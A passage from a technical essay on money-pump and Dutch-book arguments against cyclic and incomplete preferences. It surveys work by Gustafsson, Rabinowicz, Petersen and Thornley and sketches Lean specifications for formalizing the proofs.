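- If it reaches the offer of A, it will hold B and have paid two fees. It prefers A with three fees paid, so it will accept.
- At the offer of B, accepting therefore leads to A with three fees paid, while refusing leaves it with C and one fee paid. It prefers C, so it will refuse.
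- At the offer of C, accepting therefore leads to C with one fee paid, while refusing leaves it with A. It prefers C with one fee paid, so it accepts.

The agent trades once and ends with C minus one fee, which it prefers to what it had at the start. Nobody has exploited it. (The comparison between C with one fee paid and A with three is not among the three hypotheses, and deriving it from them would again require transitivity. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz list the corresponding preference in their version as a further assumption.)

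Backward induction is convenient for cyclic preferences because each choice here is between two results. A resolute chooser has to select a plan from the whole set, and a preference relation alone does not determine which one, because each of the four endpoints is worse than some other. Rabinowicz therefore starts from a function that picks the choiceworthy options from each set. He calls a cycle benign if the function picks at least one option from the set of all the cycle's members, and vicious if it picks none.

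### Repeated offers

The sophisticated chooser avoided exploitation because the exploiter left after a refusal. Rabinowicz had once accepted sophisticated choice as a general defence of cyclic preferences against exploitation, but in 1997 he found a pump that defeats it. His persistent exploiter makes exactly three offers, repeating any offer that the agent refuses. The table shows the simplified version by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, where only the trade from B to A costs money.

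| Offers left | Agent holds | Final result if it accepts | Final result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | C |
| 1 | B | A⁻ | B |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | A⁻ | B |
| 3 | A | A⁻ | B |

In every row, the agent prefers the result of accepting. So it makes all three trades and ends with A⁻, although it could have kept A by refusing each time.

This pump needs a premise about the agent's later rationality. The last row relies on what the agent would do after refusing the first offer, but the argument implies that refusing would be a mistake. An agent that has just made a mistake may have grounds to expect another. Gustafsson describes an agent that predicts it would foolishly refuse both remaining offers after taking C, but would act sensibly after keeping A. It expects to end with C if it takes C now and with B if it keeps A for now. It prefers B to C, so it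 keeps A and escapes the pump. Its prediction is consistent with its being rational, because it would choose foolishly only after an irrational choice.

Rabinowicz argued that a single slip would not shake an agent confident of its own rationality. Dougherty replies in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this defence leaves out agents with only weak confidence, and that an agent that refused twice would have good reason to suspect more than a slip.

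### Dominance instead of prediction

Dougherty's own pump works regardless of what the agent predicts about its later choices. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and she starts with a pint of each. A seller offers her strawberry in exchange for vanilla plus some money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. He makes all three offers whatever she answers.

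Suppose Jones will accept the last two offers. If she also accepts the offer of strawberry, she ends with one pint of each flavour and less money. If she refuses it, she ends with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. She prefers a pint of strawberry to a pint of vanilla plus the fee, so she prefers to accept. Dougherty lists all eight combinations of answers and shows that accepting each offer is better for her whatever she does about the others. If she accepts all three, she has the ice cream she began with and less money.

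The argument assumes that the agent's preference between two flavours does not depend on what else she has. It therefore fails for someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but transitive once they have two or more. It also doesn't apply to options that nobody can hold together, like the academic's three contracts. Dougherty further assumes that the agent's choices are causally independent. If refusing strawberry would cause her to refuse everything else, she should refuse it and keep her money.

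A proof assistant could check this pump by going through the eight combinations, four of which form a cycle. Accepting everything is better for Jones than refusing only the strawberry. Refusing only the strawberry is better than accepting only the last offer, which is better than refusing everything. But refusing everything is better than accepting everything, because it leaves her with the same ice cream and more money.

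The structure resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player has a dominant option but both do worse if they take it than if neither did. The philosopher Brian Hedden uses this comparison to defend agents that a money pump exploits, since both prisoners may be rational. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners have conflicting preferences, whereas the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout and should be able to coordinate with itself.

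Another way to avoid questions about the future is to make all the offers at once. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that parallel objections apply to that version.

### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz remove most of the premise about later rationality by reversing the order of the offers. The exploiter first invites the agent to pay a small sum and keep A. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers to swap A for B, and if the agent refuses again, to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the trading. The table is easiest to read from the bottom row up.

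| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to keep A | A⁻ | B |
| Swap A for B | B | C |
| Swap A for C | C | A |

The agent prefers to accept in each row, so it pays at once for something it could have kept for free.

In this tree every choice that backward induction recommends is final, so the argument only has to assume that the agent stays rational, and trusts its own rationality, at points it can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose refusing to pay is rational. The agent then reaches the offer of B still rational and still trusting its own rationality. If refusing B were also rational, the agent would go on to take C, so refusing B would amount to choosing C over B. The agent prefers B to C, so it would take B. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing B over A⁻. But the agent prefers A⁻ to B, so refusing to pay is irrational, which contradicts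 the supposition.

This proves only that refusing to pay is irrational, and paying might be irrational too. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that one can consistently suppose that paying is rational. A formal proof that the agent pays would need the assumption that some option is rational at each choice point.

The same design works for longer cycles, with one offer for each option. If the agent would keep every preference in the cycle even when the preferred option costs an extra cent, the exploiter can also build a much longer tree in which each successive option costs a cent less than the one before. The agent then pays more than a million dollars at the first offer. The proof is by induction on the length of the tree, and proof assistants handle induction well.

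The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a policy called self-regulation that would stop this pump. Under this policy, the agent avoids, where it can, any option that may lead to an outcome it would not choose if offered all the possible final outcomes at once. It would not choose A⁻, so it refuses to pay. Gustafsson argues that the proof above still counts against such an agent, and he constructs another pump that the policy does not stop.

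In that pump, the agent starts with a gamble that gives equal chances of A, B and C. It can pay one fee to keep the gamble and end the trading. If it refuses, it learns which prize it has won and can then pay two fees to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B. It will make the swap, so refusing leaves it with equal chances of the same three prizes, minus two fees. Losing one fee is better than losing two, so the agent pays the single fee at the start.

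This pump assumes that the agent cares only about the probability of each prize, not about which event brings it. Gustafsson notes that the same gambles cause a problem even without an exploiter. The swapped gamble gives a better outcome in every event, even after two fees, yet it offers the same prizes with the same probabilities as the original gamble, minus the two fees.

### Resolute choice and the past

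Backward induction assumes Decision-Tree Separability, so it ignores whatever the agent can no longer reach. A resolute chooser still takes those options into account. When asked to pay at the start, it plans to refuse everything, and when offered C it keeps A even though it prefers C. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* says that the principle leaves agents without memory. This slightly overstates the problem, because the agent may remember everything that has happened. But the principle does forbid the agent from looking at the final outcomes and committing to a plan, which is the strategy the post has in mind.

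Gustafsson examines six accounts of how resolute choice might work and rejects them all. If adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, the agent avoids the money pump only by giving up its cyclic preferences, which is what the argument is meant to support. If adopting the plan makes the agent unable to accept later offers, it has used an option that was not in the decision tree. If the agent chooses A while preferring C, Gustafsson considers that irrational, because its preferences already take account of everything it cares about. This last reply is the weakest, because defenders of resolute choice think that rationality applies to whole plans and do not accept that each choice must match the agent's preference at the time.

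Rabinowicz takes a position between the two. According to the abstract of *Money Pump with Foresight*, he doubts that exploitability proves irrationality. He holds that a resolute chooser cannot be exploited, but that rationality does not require anyone to be resolute.

An agent that refuses every offer is immune to money pumps, whatever its preferences are. In *On Money Pumps* (2001), Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden define immunity formally and add a requirement called maximal opportunism. They prove that behaviour can meet both conditions and still satisfy none of the standard consistency assumptions. To derive choices that fit a single ordering and obey the sure-thing principle, they need two further conditions together with maximal opportunism. (The sure-thing principle requires that if an agent would prefer an option whether it knew an event would happen or knew it would not, it also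 prefers that option before finding out.) Immunity to money pumps therefore does not imply transitive preferences without further premises about how the agent chooses.

Gustafsson's conclusion also applies to agents that never meet an exploiter, because he assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an irrational choice in at least one possible situation.

### States and histories

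So far, an outcome has been what the agent holds at the end and how much money it has. If an outcome is instead the complete history of the agent's trades, then "kept A throughout" and "traded A for C, C for B and B for A, and paid three fees" are different outcomes. An agent that pays for the round trip may prefer the second history to the first, so its preferences need not be cyclic.

Any rule for choosing in a finite tree, however foolish, maximizes expected utility for some utility function over complete histories. Let the utility of a history be minus the number of times the agent departs from the rule. From any choice point, following the rule adds no departures and doing anything else adds at least one, so the rule maximizes expected utility at every point, including points that the agent would never reach. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has used a similar construction to argue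 that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. If outcomes are histories, saying that an agent maximizes expected utility rules out no behaviour, and the claim that cyclic choosers lose money is false.

A formal statement therefore has to restrict the outcomes, but it can restrict them too much. Gustafsson discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options, because staying would then be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle if the outcomes record only where the person goes, but not if they also record cowardice.

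Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This rule allows the person to care about cowardice, but it does not allow the agent in a money pump to care about having been pumped, because Gustafsson regards the lost chance to keep A for free as a sunk cost. The rule is reasonable, but it uses the notion of rationality that the argument is supposed to clarify, and a proof assistant cannot apply it, so someone has to choose the type of outcomes by hand. The safest way to formalize this is to let the agent rank complete histories and explicitly assume that its ranking depends only on its final holding and its money. Readers who think that history matters can then reject that assumption.

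### A specification for a proof library

Under Gustafsson's definition, an agent is exploited only if it ends with what it would have had by refusing every offer, minus some money. The sophisticated chooser that ends with C minus one fee is therefore not exploited. A weaker definition would count an agent as exploited whenever it ends with something worse than another available outcome. This would make the theorem trivial, because every endpoint in the original pump is worse than some other endpoint, so an agent with cyclic preferences would be exploited whatever it did.

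The decision trees should be finite. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers in which each trade brings more money, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay extra. Even an agent with transitive preferences seems to have reason to accept each offer, and backward induction cannot start because there is no last choice.

| Part | Type or definition | Hypotheses to state |
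|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A pair consisting of an item and an amount of money, computed from the history | The ranking of histories depends only on this pair |
| Preferences | Any relation on these pairs, with no axioms built in | The preferences form a cycle; less money is worse |
| Fees | A positive amount of money | The preferences that have to survive the fee, and at what levels of wealth |
| Trees | Finite trees of offers, with chance events where a pump uses gambles | The agent knows the tree, including what follows a refusal |
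| Choice rule | Myopic, sophisticated or resolute | Later rationality for backward induction; separable preferences and causal independence for dominance |
| Exploitation | The agent ends with the item it would have kept by refusing everything, and with less money | None |

The pump that demands payment at the start is the best one to formalize first. In Lean, the tree and the sophisticated chooser could look like this:

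```
inductive Tree (O : Type) where
  | done (o : O)
  | offer (accept refuse : Tree O)

def solve {O : Type} (better : O → O → Bool) : Tree O → O
  | .done o => o
  | .offer yes no =>
      if better (solve better yes) (solve better no)
      then solve better yes else solve better no
```

The theorem would be that if A⁻ ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, then `solve` returns A⁻ for this pump's tree. Adding the assumption A ≻ A⁻ makes the result a loss. The proof consists of unfolding the definition three times.

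This version builds in two of the disputed premises. Separability holds by definition because `solve` takes only the remaining part of the tree as input. Modeling a resolute chooser would require a function that also takes the earlier part of the tree and the agent's plan. The function also solves every branch, including those the agent could reach only by mistake, so it assumes that the agent would choose rationally even there. A formalization of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's weaker premise would have to define which choices are rational, assume trust in the agent's rationality only at points that rational choices can reach, and prove the result by contradiction, as they do.

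## Money pumps against incomplete preferences

An agent that follows cyclic preferences can face offers that lead it to pay for nothing. A preferential gap is less dangerous because it leaves the agent free to refuse the trade that would hurt it. Whether an agent with gaps loses anything therefore depends on how it chooses when its preferences don't decide between the options.

### The standard case

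In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley describes someone who has to choose between a scuba-diving holiday (A) and a safari (B) and finds it impossible to compare them. Let A⁻ be the same scuba holiday at an extra cost of $20. Suppose the traveller prefers A to A⁻ but has a preferential gap between B and each of them. A traveller who was indifferent between A and B would instead strictly prefer B to A⁻, because A⁻ costs $20 more than A.

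The traveller has booked A, and a broker announces two offers: to swap A for B and then, if the traveller accepts, to swap B for A⁻. Neither swap goes against a preference, so the traveller may accept both. If they do, they end up with the holiday they started with and $20 less. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

The traveller may just as well keep A or stop at B. If they tossed a fair coin at every gap, they would make both swaps a quarter of the time, so the expected cost over ten separate holidays would be $50.

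### What the pump proves

An outcome is dominated if the agent strictly prefers another outcome that it could have reached from the start of the tree. This definition works here because any finite set of outcomes has an undominated member if strict preference is transitive. It was useless for cyclic preferences because they can make every outcome dominated. A choice rule respects the agent's preferences if it never picks an option when the agent strictly prefers another one still available.

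Two claims are easy to confuse:

- **Possible loss.** In some tree, some series of choices that the preferences allow ends in a dominated outcome.
- **Unavoidable loss.** For every choice rule that respects the preferences, there is some tree in which the rule leads to a dominated outcome.

The broker's two offers prove only that an agent with incomplete preferences can end up with a dominated outcome. An argument that capable agents must have complete preferences requires a stronger claim, roughly that no decision rule both respects the incomplete preferences and avoids dominated outcomes in every tree. If such a rule exists, a capable agent could adopt it.

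### A rule that avoids the loss

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed such a rule, under which an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it strictly prefers that option to. A traveller who has swapped A for B has turned down A, so they refuse A⁻ and go on safari. Refusing doesn't violate their preferences, because they had none between B and A⁻.

The rule is easiest to verify for an agent that holds one option at a time, receives a series of offers, and keeps what it has whenever it refuses. If the agent remembers every option it has held or refused, it can always arrange that none of them is better than what it holds. This is true at the start, when it remembers only h, the option it holds. Now suppose somebody offers it x.

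- If the agent prefers x to h, it accepts. Nothing it remembers can be better than x, because by transitivity that option would also be better than h.
- If the agent does not prefer x to h, it can refuse, and h is still no worse than anything it remembers, including x. It may also accept x, as long as it remembers nothing better.

By induction, the agent never ends up with something worse than an option it has held or refused, and it never acts against a preference. It doesn't need to know which offers are coming or how many.

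The proof needs transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a preferential gap between X and Z. It swaps X for Z and is then offered Y in exchange for Z. Its preferences require the trade because it prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids it because the agent has already turned down X, which it prefers to Y.

Other trees also require foresight. Suppose the traveller can keep A or visit a second broker, who offers only A⁻ or the scuba holiday at an extra $40. A traveller who visits without knowing this turns down A and is left with only options that the rule forbids. Thornley therefore assumes that the agent knows the whole tree, can predict its later choices by backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. If an agent loses money because it didn't know about an offer, its preferences may not be at fault.

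With those assumptions, the rule works in any finite tree without chance events. At least one outcome reachable from the start is undominated, and the agent moves only to points from which it can still reach such an outcome. Until the tree ends, each of these points has a move to another, so the agent never gets stuck and ends with an undominated outcome. No outcome that was still available was better, so the rule respects the agent's preferences throughout. The claim that loss is unavoidable is therefore false.

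### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a more general version. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also avoids the sure losses and missed sure gains that its preferences merely allow. The traveller who tosses coins is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

Petersen starts by assuming strong acyclicity instead of transitivity. Strong acyclicity requires that if a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. The agent with a gap between X and Z satisfies this. For choosing from a fixed set, Petersen uses strong maximality, a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another, then any option the agent considers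 equally good as an eliminated one, and so on. If an agent prefers X to Y, is indifferent between Y and Z, and has a gap between X and Z, only X survives. Richard Bradley shows that strong acyclicity, which he calls Suzumura consistency, is exactly what guarantees that at least one option survives.

Petersen's rule for trees is Dynamic Strong Maximality. An agent may follow a plan from a given point if the plan meets two conditions:

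- It is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was more choiceworthy earlier.

After swapping A for B, the traveller can still end with B or A⁻, and both are strongly maximal. But at the start, when A was available, B was acceptable and A⁻ was not, so the second condition eliminates A⁻. Petersen's summary instead excludes plans "previously strictly dominated by any other such plan", where the other plans are those still available and acceptable. Read literally, this would let the traveller take A⁻, because the only plan that dominated it led to A, which is no longer available. A formalization of the rule should therefore use choiceworthiness.

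For trees without chance events, the theorem is that an agent that uses this rule to reconsider its plans at every point can reach all the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and no others. The proof relies on the fact that removing options never creates a new reason to eliminate one that survived, so an outcome that was acceptable at the start stays acceptable for as long as the agent can reach it. While any such outcome is reachable, the second condition excludes every outcome that was unacceptable at the start, so the agent never abandons its last route to an acceptable one.

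Ordinary backward induction doesn't give this result. Suppose the traveller holds A⁻ and can either keep it or go to a desk that offers a choice between A and B. The `solve` function written for cyclic preferences returns a refusal whenever it finds no strict preference. If B is the default at the desk, it predicts that the traveller would leave with B. Since B is not preferred to A⁻, its solution is to keep A⁻, although A was available. More generally, standard maximal choice combined with backward induction does not guarantee dynamic consistency, as *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, the abstract of a talk by Petersen, explains. Even a more careful procedure that works through each way of resolving a tie can fail when it uses strong maximality. Petersen proves that backward induction succeeds with his dynamic rule.

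He extends the theorems to trees with chance events, where a plan specifies what to do after each possible event. He represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, and the agent prefers one plan to another only if all the functions agree. One theorem requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, and another, for backward induction, drops this condition. Both assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same as it moves through the tree.

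These results differ in how close they are to being ready for a proof assistant.

| Result | State of the mathematics | What a formalizer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering plans in a tree without chance | Ready | Finite trees and the elimination procedure |
| Backward induction in such a tree | Nearly ready | An exact definition of how the agent works through ties |
| Trees with chance events | Needs more hypotheses | Conditional plans, a given set of utility functions and stable preferences |
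| Gaps persist when the agent knows the tree | A conceptual argument | A definition of behaving as if preferences were complete |
| Limits on how many gaps disappear when new options appear | Ready in trees without chance | A way to join the old and new trees |

The post's appendix refers readers to a later version for most of the precise statements. Petersen's personal page lists *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, and a formalizer should probably start with that paper.

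### Options already turned down

Thornley's rule violates Decision-Tree Separability because it makes the choice between B and A⁻ depend on A, which the traveller can no longer have. This looks like a serious problem given Gustafsson's definition of a final outcome, which describes everything the agent cares about. Suppose two travellers have the same preferences and face the same choice between B and A⁻, but only one of them has turned down A. The rule forbids that traveller to take A⁻ but permits the other to take it. By Gustafsson's definition, neither of them cares about the difference between their situations.

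However, a traveller with a gap needs some way to choose, and their preferences don't provide one. Few people would object to tossing a coin, although the traveller doesn't care how it lands either. Remembering what they turned down is at least as good a method, and it saves $20. Resolute choice is harder to defend for someone with cyclic preferences, who must sometimes keep A while preferring C.

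Seamus Bradley concludes from his own puzzle that an agent can be dynamically rational with incomplete preferences, and that preference and rational permission are related more subtly than people usually assume. The holiday pump supports this. It's reasonable to permit either option when B and A⁻ are the only ones offered, but that doesn't settle whether both remain permissible after the traveller has turned down A. Separability requires that they do, and a defender of incomplete preferences can deny that premise. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post, rejects separability for "updateless" agents, roughly the alignment community's name for resolute choosers.

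Gustafsson also gives a version of the pump meant to force the loss. It relies on a precautionary principle, roughly that an agent should avoid a later choice that could make it worse off and could not make it better off. On this principle, the traveller shouldn't swap A for B, because they might then accept A⁻. But the traveller controls the later choice, so if they will refuse A⁻, they don't need to guard against accepting it.

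### What an agent gains by filling its gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps does better, even by its own standards, if it commits to more complete preferences. In their example, two people share a pizza, and either can veto any exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both, so the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. This is the same pattern as in the holiday example, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as A⁻ and anchovy as B.

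The pair turns down every exchange of mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, but they could agree to allow both. If the two exchanges happen equally often, the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If one would happen more often than the other, the pair can agree to allow it only with some probability, chosen to keep the frequency of anchovy the same.

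The argument also applies to the traveller. Suppose the traveller starts with A⁻ or B, with equal probability, and then receives one offer to swap it for A or B, again with equal probability. They always accept A for A⁻. Their policy for the two gaps determines the probability of each outcome.

| Policy at the gaps | A | A⁻ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever they hold | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Swap A⁻ for B, and B for A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
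| Swap A⁻ for B, but keep B | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Keep A⁻, but swap B for A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Making both swaps is better for the traveller than always keeping what they hold, because the probability of a safari stays the same and a 1/4 chance of A⁻ becomes a 1/4 chance of A. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that a traveller who treats every gap as a reason not to swap misses a sure improvement.

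A traveller who compares whole plans in advance, as Petersen's rule requires, would reject the policy of staying put even with incomplete preferences. But each of the three remaining policies is best for some complete ranking. Making both swaps is best for someone who ranks A over B over A⁻, keeping B is best for someone who ranks B first, and keeping A⁻ is best for someone who ranks B last.

The proof of the complete-class theorem explains why this happens. Suppose finitely many utility functions represent the agent's preferences, so that it prefers one plan to another exactly when every function gives the first a higher expected utility. Suppose also that the agent can randomize between plans. The proof's separation argument still works if we replace the states with these functions, and it gives each function a weight instead of a prior probability. If no other plan is better under every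 function, the chosen plan maximizes the expected value of the functions' weighted average, which is itself a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell go further and claim that an agent with this pattern of gaps can always make a *strict* improvement. This depends on which trades are offered. If the traveller always starts with A⁻ and is only ever offered B, no policy turns A⁻ into A, and filling the gap brings no sure gain. They describe the argument as intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and they list other problems with it. Their agents look ahead when they sign the agreement but not when they trade. The argument also assumes that the two people agree on how likely each offer is. Wentworth has suggested that missing trades matter less in a large world with many opportunities. This is plausible, but a formal theorem would have to specify which trades have a positive probability.

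### Whether the gaps disappear from behaviour

If an agent that avoids dominated outcomes always ends up acting as though its preferences were complete, its preferential gaps may make no practical difference. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. It matters to him because Thornley wants to use such gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

In Section 3.1 of the post, Petersen and Eric Chen argue that knowing the decision tree doesn't remove any gaps in the agent's preferences. Their example is a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone to either. Petersen's criterion is which options were permissible before the agent chose, and the rule doesn't change those.

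Wentworth objects in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that this moves the problem to the first moment, when the agent picks a plan and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that a complete ranking would make wrong predictions in other situations. Suppose an observer sees that the traveller will take either A or B from a choice of A, A⁻ and B, and concludes that they are indifferent between A and B. If B⁺ is a slightly better safari than B, the observer will predict that the traveller always takes B⁺ from a choice of A, B and B⁺, but the traveller may still take A.

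This reply works best when the choices are separate problems. Suppose the traveller knows they will face both choices and take both holidays, and doesn't mind the order. Taking B and then A is worse than taking A and then B⁺, so Petersen's rule forbids it. The traveller can still take A both times, or B and then B⁺. Planning ahead therefore rules out combinations of choices that would be acceptable if the traveller faced each choice alone.

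Another comment on the post reverses the pump. The traveller starts with A⁻ and can swap it for B, then B for A. Under Petersen's rule they may end with A or B, but not with A⁻, so they must make the first swap even though they have no preference between A⁻ and B. Petersen answers that neither A nor B has become mandatory. That is correct, but it would not reassure anyone who wanted the traveller never to exchange one kind of holiday for the other. Wentworth's objection is about the agent's actual choices, not the permissible ones that Petersen's theorem describes.

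Petersen also has results for agents that discover new options along the way. When a tree turns out to be larger, some gaps can disappear, but only if it contains new outcomes. Suppose the traveller swaps A for B and only then learns that they can swap B for A⁻. An extended version of the rule makes them keep B, so they now reliably choose B over A⁻ despite the gap.

Only a limited number of gaps can disappear in this way. Petersen divides the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare two outcomes exactly when they are in the same class. He proves that the choice always stays open between at least as many outcomes as there are classes. In the holiday example, the classes are {A, A⁻} and {B}, and the traveller can always choose freely between A and B.

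Such classes exist only if comparability is transitive, which rules out many ordinary gaps. Suppose the traveller would rather take either holiday than stay at home. They can compare scuba with home and home with safari, but not scuba with safari. Comparability isn't transitive in the shared pizza example either, because both people rank sausage first and cheese last. The theorem covers gaps that remain however much either option is improved or made worse, such as those between options that differ in some fixed feature. Thornley's proposal is meant to create such gaps between futures in which shutdown happens at different times.

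### Maximizing a total extension

An agent can avoid the pump more simply by filling the gaps in its preferences arbitrarily and keeping the resulting ranking. Mathlib's theorem on extending partial orders guarantees that this is always possible. The traveller might rank A over B over A⁻ and give them utilities of 2, 1 and 0. In any finite decision tree they know, they then aim for the reachable outcome with the highest utility. Any outcome they strictly preferred to that one would have a higher utility, so the outcome they reach is undominated.

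This agent needs no memory, and ordinary backward induction works for it. It also obeys separability, so separability alone doesn't cause the loss. The pump also requires the premise that the agent may take either of two options whenever a gap in its preferences leaves both open. When outcomes are lotteries, the agent can use one of the utility functions that represent its preferences, or a weighted average of them. An arbitrary ranking of lotteries might not correspond to any expected utility.

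The extension avoids losses, but it isn't a ranking the traveller already had. The traveller could equally well have ranked B over A over A⁻, and nothing in their preferences favours one extension over the other. An observer who saw only the traveller's choices might still be unable to tell that the ranking was new, because an agent that sticks to an arbitrary ranking behaves exactly like one that has always had it.

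Maximizing an extension is simpler than following Petersen's rule, so a designer who only wants to avoid dominated outcomes has little reason to preserve gaps. But a designer who wants the gaps for another purpose can keep them without accepting dominated outcomes. Neither case supports the claim that avoiding losses *requires* complete preferences.

### A specification for a proof library

The `Tree` type defined for cyclic preferences can be reused here. Two more definitions in Lean express what counts as a loss:

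```
def outcomes {O : Type} : Tree O → Set O
  | .done o => {o}
  | .offer yes no => outcomes yes ∪ outcomes no

def Dominated {O : Type} (better : O → O → Prop)
    (t : Tree O) (o : O) : Prop :=
  ∃ x ∈ outcomes t, better x o
```

The tree `t` must be the original one. If a formalizer used only the part that remains after the traveller swaps A for B, A⁻ would count as undominated and the pump would disappear.

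| Part | Definition | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | A strict partial order on outcomes | Transitive, and nothing is better than itself; no completeness |
| Gap | Two outcomes that the agent does not rank and does not regard as equally good | Needs a weak preference relation as well as the strict one |
| Memory | The set of outcomes the agent could once have reached but no longer can | Starts empty and grows with each move |
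| Choice rule | A function from the memory and the remaining tree to a set of permitted moves | Permits a move only if it keeps an undominated outcome within reach |
| Dominated outcome | An outcome worse than some outcome reachable from the start | None |

The theorem that a loss is possible then applies to a different rule, which has no memory and permits any outcome that isn't worse than another still available. The broker's tree is the proof. For the rule with memory, the main theorem is that every permitted series of moves ends in an undominated outcome.

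The library should include two more theorems alongside that one. The first should state that some move is always permitted, because a rule that permitted no moves would satisfy the original theorem trivially. Maximizing a total extension would still satisfy both, so to show that the preference gaps remain, the second should state that the agent may reach *every* undominated outcome, which in the broker's tree means both A and B.

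Adding memory makes the computation harder. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, points out that an agent that gives up separability can no longer use dynamic programming, which solves a large tree by solving its parts independently. This hardly matters in a tree without chance events, because a program can find the undominated outcomes once and then follow any path to one of them. But if the tree has chance events, the program has to compare whole plans. A single chance event with ten possible results, each followed by a choice between two options, gives 1,024 plans. Jaffray proposes ways to implement resolute choice that avoid dominated strategies and remain tractable, but a first formalization would do better to leave chance out.

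## Bets placed over time

In the money pumps, the agent's options changed between choices, but its preferences did not. When an agent learns something, its betting quotients change, and a bookmaker who trades with it before and after can profit from the difference. The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book of this kind, which Paul Teller published in 1973. It is meant to show that agents should conditionalize. An agent conditionalizes if, on learning E, it changes its probability for H to its earlier probability for H given E, which is P(H and E)/P(E).

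### The Lewis–Teller bets

Suppose an agent gives E a probability of 0.5, and gives H a conditional probability of 0.8 given E. On learning E, however, it will move to 0.6 in H. A bookmaker can make three trades with it:

- Today, the agent buys a bet on H conditional on E for 0.80. If E is true, this works like an ordinary bet on H. If E is false, the bookmaker refunds the 0.80.
- Today, the agent also buys a side bet for 0.10 that pays 0.20 if E is true.
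- If E turns out to be true, the agent sells the bookmaker a bet on H for 0.60, its new quotient.

If E is true, the agent has bought a bet on H for 0.80 and sold the same bet for 0.60, so it loses 0.20 whether or not H is true. It makes 0.10 on the side bet, for a net loss of 0.10. If E is false, the agent gets its 0.80 back, makes no later trade, and loses the 0.10 it paid for the side bet.

In general, let c be the agent's conditional probability for H given E, and c′ the lower probability it will give H after learning E. The side bet costs the agent (c − c′)P(E) and pays c − c′ if E is true. Over all the trades, the agent loses (c − c′)P(E) in every state. If c′ is higher than c, the bookmaker reverses every trade and wins (c′ − c)P(E).

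The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy builds the conditional bet from two ordinary ones, a bet on "H and E" and a bet on "not E" that pays the refund, so the agent doesn't need any special attitude to conditional bets. The table gives the agent's gain from each bet.

| Bet | E and H | E and not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1 on "H and E" for 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Buys 0.80 on "not E" for 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.40 |
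| Buys 0.20 on E for 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sells 1 on H for 0.60 after learning E | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, adds that the exploiter can pay a small premium on each trade. If the premium is 0.02, the agent considers each of the four trades strictly favourable but still loses at least 0.02. The argument therefore works even for an agent that turns down bets it thinks are merely fair.

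### Why conditionalizing agents are safe

An argument for conditionalization also needs the converse, that this kind of exploitation fails against an agent that conditionalizes. Suppose the agent's initial quotients are probabilities, the evidence will be one of E₁, …, Eₙ, and the agent will buy sᵢ bets on H if it learns Eᵢ. Its gain from the later trades is

s₁1[E₁](1[H] − P(H given E₁)) + … + sₙ1[Eₙ](1[H] − P(H given Eₙ)).

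Under the agent's probabilities today, the i-th term has an expected value of sᵢ(P(H and Eᵢ) − P(H given Eᵢ)P(Eᵢ)), which is zero. Today's trades also have an expected value of zero, so the total does too. The total therefore cannot be negative in every state, because its expected value would then be negative. Skyrms similarly says that betting against a conditionalizing agent over two days can achieve nothing that bets placed today could not.

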